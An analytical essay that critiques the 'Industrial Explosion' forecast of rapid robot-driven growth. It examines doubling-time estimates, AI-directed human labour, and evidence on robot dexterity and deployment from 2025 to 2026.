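# Robot Dexterity and Deployment Limits as an Objection to "The Industrial Explosion"

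## May 2025: what the paper predicts and how it estimates robot growth

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly accelerating growth in physical production, which would begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. The term echoes "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI, which most analysts have focused on. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) sketches the physical counterpart and roughly estimates its speed. Davidson and Hadshar wrote it at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and published it in May 2025 as a "rough research note", warning that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

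An obvious objection to the forecast is that robots are still clumsy and unreliable compared with human workers, and that factories, parts and machines take years to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar anticipated much of this, so it matters which points they claim and which they only assume.

Two months earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had set out the economic reasoning in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They observe that machines have already taken over much of manufacturing without causing explosive growth. They explain that machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so labour becomes scarce as machines accumulate. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, this limit would disappear. The same industrial base could then extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips for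 the AI that controls it all, doubling many times.

### Three stages and several concessions

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to pass through three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work and AI systems tell them what to do. This stage comes first because it needs only cognitive advances. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could follow each task, give advice in real time and coordinate many people on one project. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold before it reaches the limits of human bodies.

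Fully autonomous robot factories come next. AI-directed robots take over the remaining physical work, including making robots. "The Industrial Explosion" describes an array of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, so the array as a whole reproduces but no single robot copies itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids (robots with roughly human form, usually two arms and either legs or a wheeled base), because most existing equipment suits human operators. Later designs could take other forms. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build, as bacteria show, so the paper predicts that designers will keep shrinking the machinery once production with large robots can't get any faster. It predicts a gradual handover from people to robots and allows that societies may choose to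 stop partway.

*The Industrial Explosion* concedes at the outset that physical automation is likely to come after cognitive automation. It argues that cognitive work in important fields such as AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, leaves documents and recordings for AI to learn from, and avoids the frictions of the real world, where data is expensive to gather. The paper also expects physical automation to progress more slowly. It estimates that AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong replied that the chip data since 2008 look more like a doubling every four to five years. One of the authors agreed, which narrows the gap between robots and chips but not between robots and algorithms.

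The bigger difference between AI software and robots is how quickly they can be copied. A company that trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but manufacturers would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even if they already had a perfect one. Davidson and Hadshar already expect robots to lag behind software, so pointing out the lag does not by itself contradict them.

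### How long a factory takes to reproduce its own value

Much of the forecast depends on the robot doubling time, the time it takes for the world's stock of robots and similar machines to double. The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar make two separate estimates of how short it could become if cheap, abundant AI ran today's physical technology.

The one they trust more starts from physical capital: the factories, machines, vehicles and infrastructure that production uses. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new physical capital a year, the stock can double in a year. For real numbers they turn to US manufacturing in 2022 and its value added, meaning the value of its output less the cost of the materials and services it bought in:

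doubling time ≈ physical capital ÷ yearly value added = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2.1 years

"The Industrial Explosion" contains two slips that could confuse a reader who checks this calculation. It labels the figures "bn" when they are trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio. Its summary table also inverts the formula, dividing value added by capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.48 per year instead of a length of time. The prose and the answer of "about two years" use the correct formula.

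"The Industrial Explosion" starts from a doubling time of two years and adjusts it in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in under one. The two-year estimate also leaves out the human labour that goes into making capital, very roughly half the cost, but the paper argues that round-the-clock operation more than makes up for this. It then assumes that superhuman AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and arrives at "roughly 1 year or less". This management factor accounts for nearly all of the reduction, but no data supports it directly. The paper takes its guesses about the gains from better-run workers and firms in the AI-directed stage, which multiply to six, and lowers them because new factories are hard to build quickly. Without the management factor, the manufacturing figures support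 a doubling time of two years.

A machine's payback time is the time it needs to produce value equal to its own cost, and it works as a doubling time only if owners reinvest everything in more machines. If they did so continuously, the 2.1 years would shrink to about 17 months, because the new machines would start contributing before the old ones had paid for themselves, though wear and construction delays would lengthen it. In the forum comments, a co-author acknowledged that the analysis implicitly assumes 100% reinvestment, that the figure today is about 20%, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued, so a one-year doubling time would become five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more careful on this point. In their toy example, automated factories can double in two years, owners devote 75% of them to building more factories, and the stock doubles about every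 two and a half years.

Another commenter complained that "The Industrial Explosion" left out raw materials. According to figures the commenter cited, opening a mine takes over a decade of exploration and feasibility work, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction and start-up. One author replied that a three-year build time does not limit robots to doubling every three years. They could double every year if each three-year cycle of mine-building multiplied the number of mines by eight, though this would take a larger share of robot labour. The arithmetic is right, but someone would have to commit to eight times as many mines three years before the robots need them, and the reply does not shorten the decade of exploration.

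### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

For the other estimate Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoids "drop from the sky tomorrow", able to do every physical task as well as a person, at today's prices, under the direction of unlimited AI. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night, which counts for a factor of three, and performs like a very good worker, which counts for another two. So it does $240,000 of work a year. Humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and the authors settle on $100,000:

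payback time ≈ cost of the robot ÷ value of its yearly work = $100,000 ÷ $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

The summary table again inverts the fraction. MacAskill and Moorhouse do nearly the same calculation, with a $100,000 robot that brings in $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, and also get a payback time of under six months.

Davidson and Hadshar think the five-month estimate is too simple. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years. Doubling the robot population requires a second factory, and the robots have to cover its whole cost within one doubling time. If manufacturers now spread the cost over ten years, the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high with a one-year doubling and five times as high with a two-year doubling. Building factories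 faster also costs more. A factory normally takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks.

They conclude that both problems fade at around two years, but their check contains another error. They write that robots would produce six times as much value in two years as in five months, enough to cover a fivefold rise in factory costs. The correct multiple is 4.8. The conclusion still holds because the factory is only part of what a robot costs. If it makes up 30% of the price, the robots' earnings catch up with the higher cost after about 15 months, within the range of one to two years they adopt. Finally, they halve that range by assuming that human cognitive labour accounts for half the cost of building a robot and that AI would do this work for almost nothing. That brings them back to about a year or less.

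The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks, because each reaches one year through a rough allowance for cheap AI labour. "The Industrial Explosion" is also inconsistent about the initial doubling time. The main text says "on the order of a year", and the appendix table gives about one year for both methods, but the same appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Oddly, most of the points just before that line suggest faster growth, namely that people will help build the early robots and that existing factories can switch to making them. The paper also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The difference between one year and a few matters because thousandfold growth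 takes ten doublings, which at a constant pace would take ten years with a one-year doubling time, or thirty if "a few" means three.

### Why growth might speed up, and where it might stop

Growth would speed up, though, if robots became cheaper to make. An experience curve describes how a product's unit cost tends to fall by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Halving the cost of making robots would double their growth rate, so the estimate depends on how many doublings of the stock it takes to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy curve for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one doubling but no raw data, so they borrow from other sectors: 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, 3 for the economy as a whole, and 0.2 for computer chips, which they set aside as a famous outlier. Some of these figures, including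 the one for the whole economy, are based on cumulative research spending rather than units produced, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that robot research doubles along with the robots. Overall, they judge that the stock will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

The table shows what that range implies for a thousandfold increase in robots, if each doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction.

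| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years to 1,000 times as many robots, first doubling takes 1 year | The same, first doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| No improvement | 10 | 30 |

So the starting pace matters about as much as the learning rate, and the paper leaves both loose.

"The Industrial Explosion" uses biology to estimate the eventual top speed of robot growth. Some bacteria double in hours but are probably too simple to build up to a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, a more conservative comparison, take about six weeks in good conditions. From these examples, the paper concludes that robot doublings could eventually take "days or weeks", which it calls an upper bound on speed. After a forum reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest design possible, a co-author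 withdrew the term "upper bound", saying that the estimate could err either way because engineers might beat the fruit fly, or the fruit fly might be incapable of rebuilding an economy. Forethought still presented the case for weekly doubling times in January 2026, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill.

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth would power about 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as human bodies. Fewer than 100,000 existed when they wrote, so the population could grow a billionfold before reaching that limit. On their experience curves, this growth would cut a one-year doubling time to a few days on the conservative setting, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the aggressive one. The last result suggests that the method doesn't work over so large an expansion. Their own caveat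 is more damaging. They applied the curve to robots alone, and if some other kind of physical capital improves more slowly and has no substitute, it would slow overall growth. Factories and power plants also start from a far larger stock than humanoids do, so they have fewer doublings ahead in which to get cheaper.

One commenter thought the authors had been too cautious about learning. A superintelligence gets more out of each experiment, so it should need fewer doublings to halve a cost. Davidson replied that this would shift the curve once and leave its slope alone. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, a world that would have reached one-month doublings with 100 billion robots would get there with 10 billion, and after that costs would fall at the old rate. (Tenfold learning is worth a little over three doublings, so on the whole-economy curve it would roughly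 double the growth rate, one time only.)

The commenter then asked whether ten-year-olds building robots with their wealthy parents' money would merely need ten times Tesla's output to match its quality. Davidson thought they would get stuck much earlier and might never make a working robot. In that case, the commenter argued, ability does change the shape of the curve. Modern engineers can get a rope bridge right the first time, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson partly agreed, saying that a superintelligence might discover better ways of organising research, much as people discovered the scientific method, and end up learning 10,000 times as much as humans from the same experience. If the gain came gradually, the curve would look permanently steeper. Neither of them had data that could settle the question, and *The Industrial Explosion* assumes only AI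 at the level of top humans. Finally, the commenter asked for dates on the paper's headline chart, whose horizontal axis is labelled only "Time".

### What the estimates take for granted

Neither estimate includes dates, because both start after the hard part of robotics has been solved. Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast robots would multiply once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. The payback calculation also assumes that the robots match human workers at today's prices. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate when these conditions will be met.

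MacAskill and Moorhouse name control and cost as the main barriers for general-purpose robots, and they rate those of 2025 about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Dexterity is the ability to handle varied objects with controlled force and precise movement. They find encouragement in teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. They cite a teleoperated surgical system that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, though their source is a paid advertisement from the manufacturer. They argue that control is a matter of better algorithms and larger AI systems, which an intelligence explosion would supply.

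Dexterity, then, mainly affects when the condition is met. It also affects the payback calculation through the sixfold multiplier. A robot that works 16 hours a day at half the speed of an average worker earns $40,000 a year, not $240,000, and takes two and a half years to repay its price, not counting the cost of a new factory. Once capable robots exist, the speed of growth depends on deployment, meaning how quickly builders can add factories and suppliers can add parts, and how much of the output owners reinvest. Even a sceptic who is entirely right about robot hands in 2026 would still have to show that capable robots would multiply slowly to refute the one-year doubling time.

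## June 2025 onward: whether people directed by AI could fill the gap before robots

Davidson and Hadshar's first reply to the objection is that physical production could grow before capable robots exist, because people already have the hands that robots lack. AI-directed human labour needs only phones to record the workers and an AI to instruct them. The recordings would also help the AI redesign the work of a whole factory or industry.

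Human labor directed by AI could spread quickly in principle, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt. When they posted the paper on LessWrong in June 2025, they wrote in the summary that this stage could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years".

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The figure is a product of three guesses:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, which they round to "about 10X"

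Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from better workers using pay and studies of how much output varies between workers doing the same job. American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, a twofold spread. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean (better than about five in six colleagues) produces 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times. The figure from a similar study is 1.9 times. Davidson and Hadshar place a worker three standard deviations above the mean at the 99.97th percentile, but the correct figure is the 99.87th, or about one worker in 740 rather than one in 3,300. They round the gain up to two times partly because AI might push people beyond today's best workers.

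The threefold gain from better-run firms comes from three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. Moving a firm up two standard deviations would raise its productivity by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use only two standard deviations for this estimate because top firms also have better equipment, which AI could not supply quickly without advanced robots.

"The Industrial Explosion" supposes that AI will make office work worthless and that many office workers will switch to manual jobs, which "could easily be another 2X". It cites no source for this doubling of the manual workforce.

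Multiplying the low estimates gives 1.6 × 1.7 × 2, or about 5.4, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Without the factor of 2 for extra workers, the low result is about 2.7. Tenfold is therefore a fair reading of the paper's own inputs, but so is a much smaller number.

Multiplying the factors also counts some gains twice if the best firms are productive partly because they hire the best workers. If staff at a top firm would be 1.5 times as productive as average wherever they worked, better management accounts for only a twofold advantage, and the total falls from 12 to 8. Davidson and Hadshar allow for better machines at top firms but not for better staff.

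A more basic problem is that the studies, as Davidson and Hadshar describe them, measure how much workers and firms differ today, not how much of the difference an AI could remove by giving instructions. The best bricklayer may be stronger or have twenty years of practice. A co-author conceded in the forum comments that it is "a bit unclear" whether instruction alone could bring workers up to the level of the best. The obvious test would compare the same manual workers with and without instructions from an AI, but they cite no such trial.

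### Whether the best workers are better than the studies suggest

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, thought the estimate might be much too low. He objected that Davidson and Hadshar had assumed a bell curve and so ruled out a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few workers are many times better than the rest. Raising everyone to the top of such a distribution would gain far more than a factor of two.

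Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that the studies he had seen usually find a bell curve, even when they measure output objectively. He had seen clearly skewed distributions only in fairly elite knowledge work. He allowed that the studies could understate the spread, because they miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale. Manheim answered that researchers find little variation if they count the dishes a cook prepares, but fat tails if they look at outcomes such as profit. He thought the hidden differences between manual workers would lie in consistency, quality and the ability to scale up.

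A co-author doubted that workers already in the top tenth could improve much in consistency or quality, or that even ideal coaching would bring the least productive people into the top 0.1%. In the same reply, the co-author acknowledged that the spread between workers could be much bigger if AI redesigned factories from scratch. When asked for evidence of fat tails among manual workers, Manheim said that he had none and that the data people collect probably wouldn't show them.

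In the paper's appendix, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much work a robot could do, citing a study that would have helped Manheim. The study measures performance in dollars and puts workers one, two and three standard deviations above average at 2, 7 and 25 times the median. Davidson and Hadshar use only the factor of two and don't say which jobs the study covers. The figures fit Manheim's distinction between output and outcomes, but they don't show that an average worker could reach those levels by following instructions. On an assembly line, the slowest station sets the pace, so even a brilliant worker adds little until someone changes the line.

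Another commenter pointed out that the estimate compares workers within one country and industry, while the gaps between countries are far larger. The commenter asked why a company couldn't hire low-skilled workers in India, train and direct them with cheap AI, and make a large profit. A co-author agreed that the estimate might be too conservative outside the United States, though factors other than workers' ability may limit output there. The commenter suspected that these would include politics and institutions.

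### Ten times the output on the same machines

Better instructions for workers don't supply more steel or electricity, and factories have little idle equipment. American factories ran at 75.9% of capacity in September 2026, a little below their average of 78.2% since 1972, according to preliminary figures in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Using all of their capacity would raise output by 32%, and matching the late-1980s peak of 85.5% would raise it by 13%. Mines were already at 87.5%, so they could produce only 14% more. A broader measure covering factories, mines and utilities was 76.4% in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026).

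These percentages don't cap output, because the Federal Reserve counts capacity as what a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, and a factory that added night shifts could exceed it. One forum commenter who looked at the room for longer hours noted that metal plants, chemical plants and most mines typically run around the clock already. For lighter manufacturing, the commenter quoted an estimate of about 100 hours a week from o3, an OpenAI model. Moving from there to all 168 hours would raise output by about two thirds, if suppliers could deliver the extra materials.

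The commenter concluded that a tenfold rise was not feasible if factories made more of the same things at current prices. It might be feasible if they switched to something much more valuable per tonne, most obviously robots. Car plants would make robots to drive existing cars instead of building new self-driving ones. People would get fewer new cars and washing machines for a while, and the commenter imagined them using laundromats and having domestic robots wash clothes by hand. This argument supports the tenfold figure as a measure of value, but only if robots are worth buying.

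A textbook production formula gives a rough idea of how much the shortage of machines matters. Suppose that labour and machines each account for half of production costs and can partly substitute for each other:

output = efficiency × √(labour × machines)

Doubling both the number of manual workers and the productivity of each one quadruples effective labour. With the same machines, output only doubles, because √4 = 2. A threefold gain from better management then makes the total increase in output sixfold, not twelvefold. With the low-end figures for workers and firms, and no new workers, output roughly doubles. Even this formula is generous in the short run, because it assumes extra people can always find something useful to do with the existing machines.

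Given enough time, people could build the missing machines, and a tenfold rise would be possible again, but achieving it "within a few years" would be harder. Tenfold growth in five years means 58% a year, while American factory capacity grew by 1% in the year to September 2026. AI-directed people would hardly do better than a fully automated economy, and the calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* suggest that even a fully automated economy that reinvested everything it could would be unable to double energy production within two years.

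### Finding the workers and telling them what to do

A forum commenter also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly. Worldwide, manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers, so even moving every office worker to a factory would not double the manual workforce. High wages could draw subsistence farmers into factories while tractors replaced their labor, but the commenter expected many former office workers to prefer unemployment benefits or a basic income to manual work. Neither author replied in the thread. Doubling is more plausible in a rich country with more office workers than manual ones, though the office workers would still have to accept the jobs.

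Another commenter didn't see the point of the stage, because "you can't micromanage someone into being good at a physical task". People need to build muscle memory, the commenter argued, and would struggle to do so if a superintelligence kept changing the process. The commenter thought it would be easier to adapt old machinery and train an AI to run it. This comment got no answer either. The point about muscle memory is strong for welding or surgery, but weaker for work where people lose time by fetching the wrong part, waiting for a decision or doing steps in the wrong order. An AI could help with those problems from the first day. The proposal to adapt old machinery also has a weakness, since it assumes that better software can make existing machines do what they currently can't.

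*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, covers a more extreme version of the same arrangement. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. They mainly discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra asks Lee about an easier milestone, in which about a thousand unskilled people keep the AI systems going by wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces.

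Lee is generally much more sceptical than Cotra about robots, but he accepts the basic idea. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. Davidson and Hadshar raise a similar worry in a footnote, where they say that higher productivity might mean less freedom and that they are claiming only that the arrangement will be possible.

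Lee rejects the figure of a thousand and suggests tens of millions. Cotra says she is imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the leftover tasks. Lee still thinks thousands would be far too few because those tasks are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb the telephone poles and pull fibre through crawl spaces, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be in Chile. He is unsure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems already depend on tens of millions of people. If both guesses are about right, AI direction would greatly reduce the skill these workers need without much reducing their number.

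That could still be valuable where skill is scarce. Clara Collier, who moderates the conversation, points out that efforts to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Lee wonders whether an AI would know enough to make up for it. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades, because so much depends on unwritten knowledge about the settings of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems might work it out by reading and experimenting. Cameras on workers would help capture the knowledge for training, but only while experienced people are still there to record.

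### Why the gain runs out

On the forum, one reader argued that these improvements would build up gradually and shouldn't count as a one-time gain. A co-author agreed that they would be spread over years but said they were capped if technology stayed constant, because there are "only so many humans to direct". The co-author added that superintelligence might eventually find ways of organising companies that increased output more than a hundredfold, in which case "one-time gain" would be a misleading name. The paper contains no evidence for a gain of that size.

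This stage differs from an industrial explosion because its gains are capped. AI-directed people can build more factories, but the factories can't produce more people, so labour would still become scarce as machines accumulate. Even the full tenfold gain is only 3.3 doublings. Spread over the decade or more that Lee expects before robots can replace people, it would mean growth of up to 26% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would then level off.

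AI-directed labour therefore weakens the objection without removing it. Even if robots stayed clumsy, people directed by AI could raise physical output above today's level and build the first robot factories, along with the mines and power plants to supply them. But those factories could begin to double without adding workers only once robots could do the remaining manual jobs. Recordings of skilled workers might help engineers train such robots, although a camera does not record how hard a hand presses.

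## 2025 to late 2026: what robots can and cannot do with their hands

The missing information about pressure is central to the case that robot dexterity will come slowly. Tesla and Figure, two American companies, plan to train their humanoid robots on video of people at work. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that video leaves out most of what a hand senses. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

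Brooks also doubts, based on the history of machine learning, that a learning system can get the right data about touch. Computers learned to transcribe speech from signals that engineers had already processed using methods from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Cameras and writing did a similar job for images and language, but nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch. Brooks put the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

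Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* extends the objection to data and machinery. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text, but no such stock of robot movements exists, and gathering one is slow. Google once ran an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock, then closed it. Automated researchers might invent better ways to learn from scarce data, but they would need to test new methods on real robots, whereas they could test a new language model entirely inside a computer.

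Even a perfect algorithm would have to work with existing hands. An average man can lift 20 kg in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand, which its maker bills as the most advanced of its kind, can carry 4 kg. One robot hand has only 17 touch sensors and another has only 94. Electric motors react slowly, produce little turning force for their weight and work badly at the size of a finger, and most joints need a gearbox. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding artificial muscles, electronic skin and ways to use fewer gearboxes. An AI could propose materials and layouts for all of these, but someone would still have to test whether a new skin survives a month of hard use. Inference Magazine accepts that good simulations would reduce the number of trials but does not say by how much.

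### Whether an AI could simply work the controls

A reader of the Inference Magazine essay replied that an intelligence explosion would make all robotics "no harder than teleoperated robotics". People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot from a distance within hours. The reader argued that if AI systems weren't much better at this than people, there hadn't been an intelligence explosion.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots have been limited by control rather than hardware. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Binder also expects engineers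 to stop designing work around human hands. For example, a robot doesn't have to grip a drill and pull its trigger if the drill is part of its arm.

Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, apparently with people controlling them remotely. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't. This is good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work. Few factories use teleoperation, but an employer who uses it still has to pay the operator, so its rarity doesn't count against Binder.

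But remote control doesn't prove that a robot can work fast enough, or for long enough, to be worth building by the million. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that lets a person control a humanoid's whole body, but the robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes. The prosthesis example also makes robots look slightly more capable than they are, because the wearer still feels forces through the arm and shoulder.

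Binder's claim about AI is weaker than the one about bodies. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This is close to true by definition, because operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. An intelligence explosion needs only AI that can do AI research, and such a system might write superb code while steering a hand badly. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains why the two skills could come apart. The company, which trains AI models to control robots, points out that people rarely write down how to move an arm, because everyone knows how and nobody can explain it. Two of its staff nevertheless side with Binder on hardware, arguing in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence has held robots back. (Sequoia is an investor in the company.)

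### Fifteen chores and fifteen harder ones

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household tasks that he thought would require new techniques. In the usual training method, a person steers a robot through a short task hundreds of times and a model learns to imitate the recordings. Holson chose tasks that seemed to need what this method lacked, such as touch, force sensing and nimble fingers. Some were as simple as opening a door with a round knob. The hardest included peeling an orange by hand and hanging up a dress shirt that started with one sleeve inside out. Entrants had to film a general-purpose robot working autonomously, in a single take at normal speed, and the robot was allowed up to ten times as long as Holson had needed.

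Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had done ten of them. Its robots went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. The company adapted its general model to each task, usually with under nine hours of data. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. A comparison model without the company's broad robot training completed none of the tasks, which supports the argument that general knowledge is no substitute for robot data.

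The count of ten is slightly generous because it includes a changed version of the key task. Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence had its robot pick a key up from a table. Holson later listed the original version as unclaimed. Some reports put the count at 11 because they include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool, against the rules.

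Still, Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. The robots had no force sensors, so the model judged force by watching the rubber fingertips and the object bend through a camera on the wrist. Brooks had argued that video alone would not be enough, so these results count against him, at least for the tasks on the list. They don't show that cameras are enough for every manual job. Brooks's example is finding something in a bag by feel, where a camera may see very little. Companies also rely on vision because of cost. A camera costs about $12 and a force sensor thousands of dollars, according to Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*.

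Hardware stopped Physical Intelligence twice. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirtsleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company RobotEra peeled one without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

Holson responded in January 2026 with a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Robots must catch a thrown egg, hammer a nail flush with the wood, put on a duvet cover, and sort a poker hand without showing it to an opponent. Around the start of September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks.

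The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August included bed-making, a task on Holson's second list, though not under his rules. In the household contest, which covered tidying and laundry, teams could step in to help their robots, but a run with help counted half (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). The humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). Running is easier to train because, as one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything", while hammers and bedsheets move when a robot touches them. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of practical work is noticing that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next.

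### Learning a job from one demonstration

Nine hours of training per task would be a serious drawback if robots needed more training for every new table, lighting condition or sock. Holson told Scientific American that such changes might make Physical Intelligence's robots fail, and that each step towards generality seemed to need ten times as much data.

Newer systems may need far less training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a model that can do some tasks absent from its training data. It could also fold laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry recordings. On 20 August the start-up Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon made a similar claim about learning tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. If this works across many jobs, much of the data objection disappears,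 because training a robot would take no longer than showing a new employee what to do.

The important questions are then how often the robot succeeds and how much the task can change. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether current robots could handle the change. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers through a service that lets them upload data and adapt a model to their own robots, so task-specific training was evidently still in use.

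Results from actual workplaces are more modest. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's, and that another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or one every 22 seconds. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot in a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute and needed five minutes of training for every new product. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Early in 2026 the head of FedEx said robots for loading trucks were "not ready for prime time yet", according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

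At 92% autonomy, a person has to step in 8% of the time. One attendant could look after about 12 robots if no two needed help at once. That would save a lot of labour, but a factory that kept adding robots would eventually need more attendants.

### Overheating, falls and a loose cable

The G1, a small and popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can't carry loads around the clock, which Davidson and Hadshar's payback estimate would require. A year or two ago it could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for half an hour or more. By July 2026 Unitree had improved this to between five and 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest, according to an analyst quoted in Understanding AI. On that schedule, a robot on duty 24 hours a day would work for eight to 14 of them. The G1 is built to be cheap, so other designs may do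 better.

Legs create a separate problem, because a walking robot that loses power falls over. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance, and that energy goes into its legs if it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, keeps its deployed robots in safety enclosures, though it plans to let them work near people by having them slow down or stop when someone approaches. This would matter little in a factory without people, where wheels or arms bolted to the floor would often do the job anyway, but it matters more while people and robots have to build such factories together.

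Agility's robots also had a fault that shows why hardware development takes time. A few robots that had been working in the field began to collapse when they crouched, then worked normally once they stood up. Engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until crouching disconnected a cable. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps. A clever AI might have diagnosed it sooner, but the robots had to take the steps first. A company with a large fleet could accumulate those steps faster.

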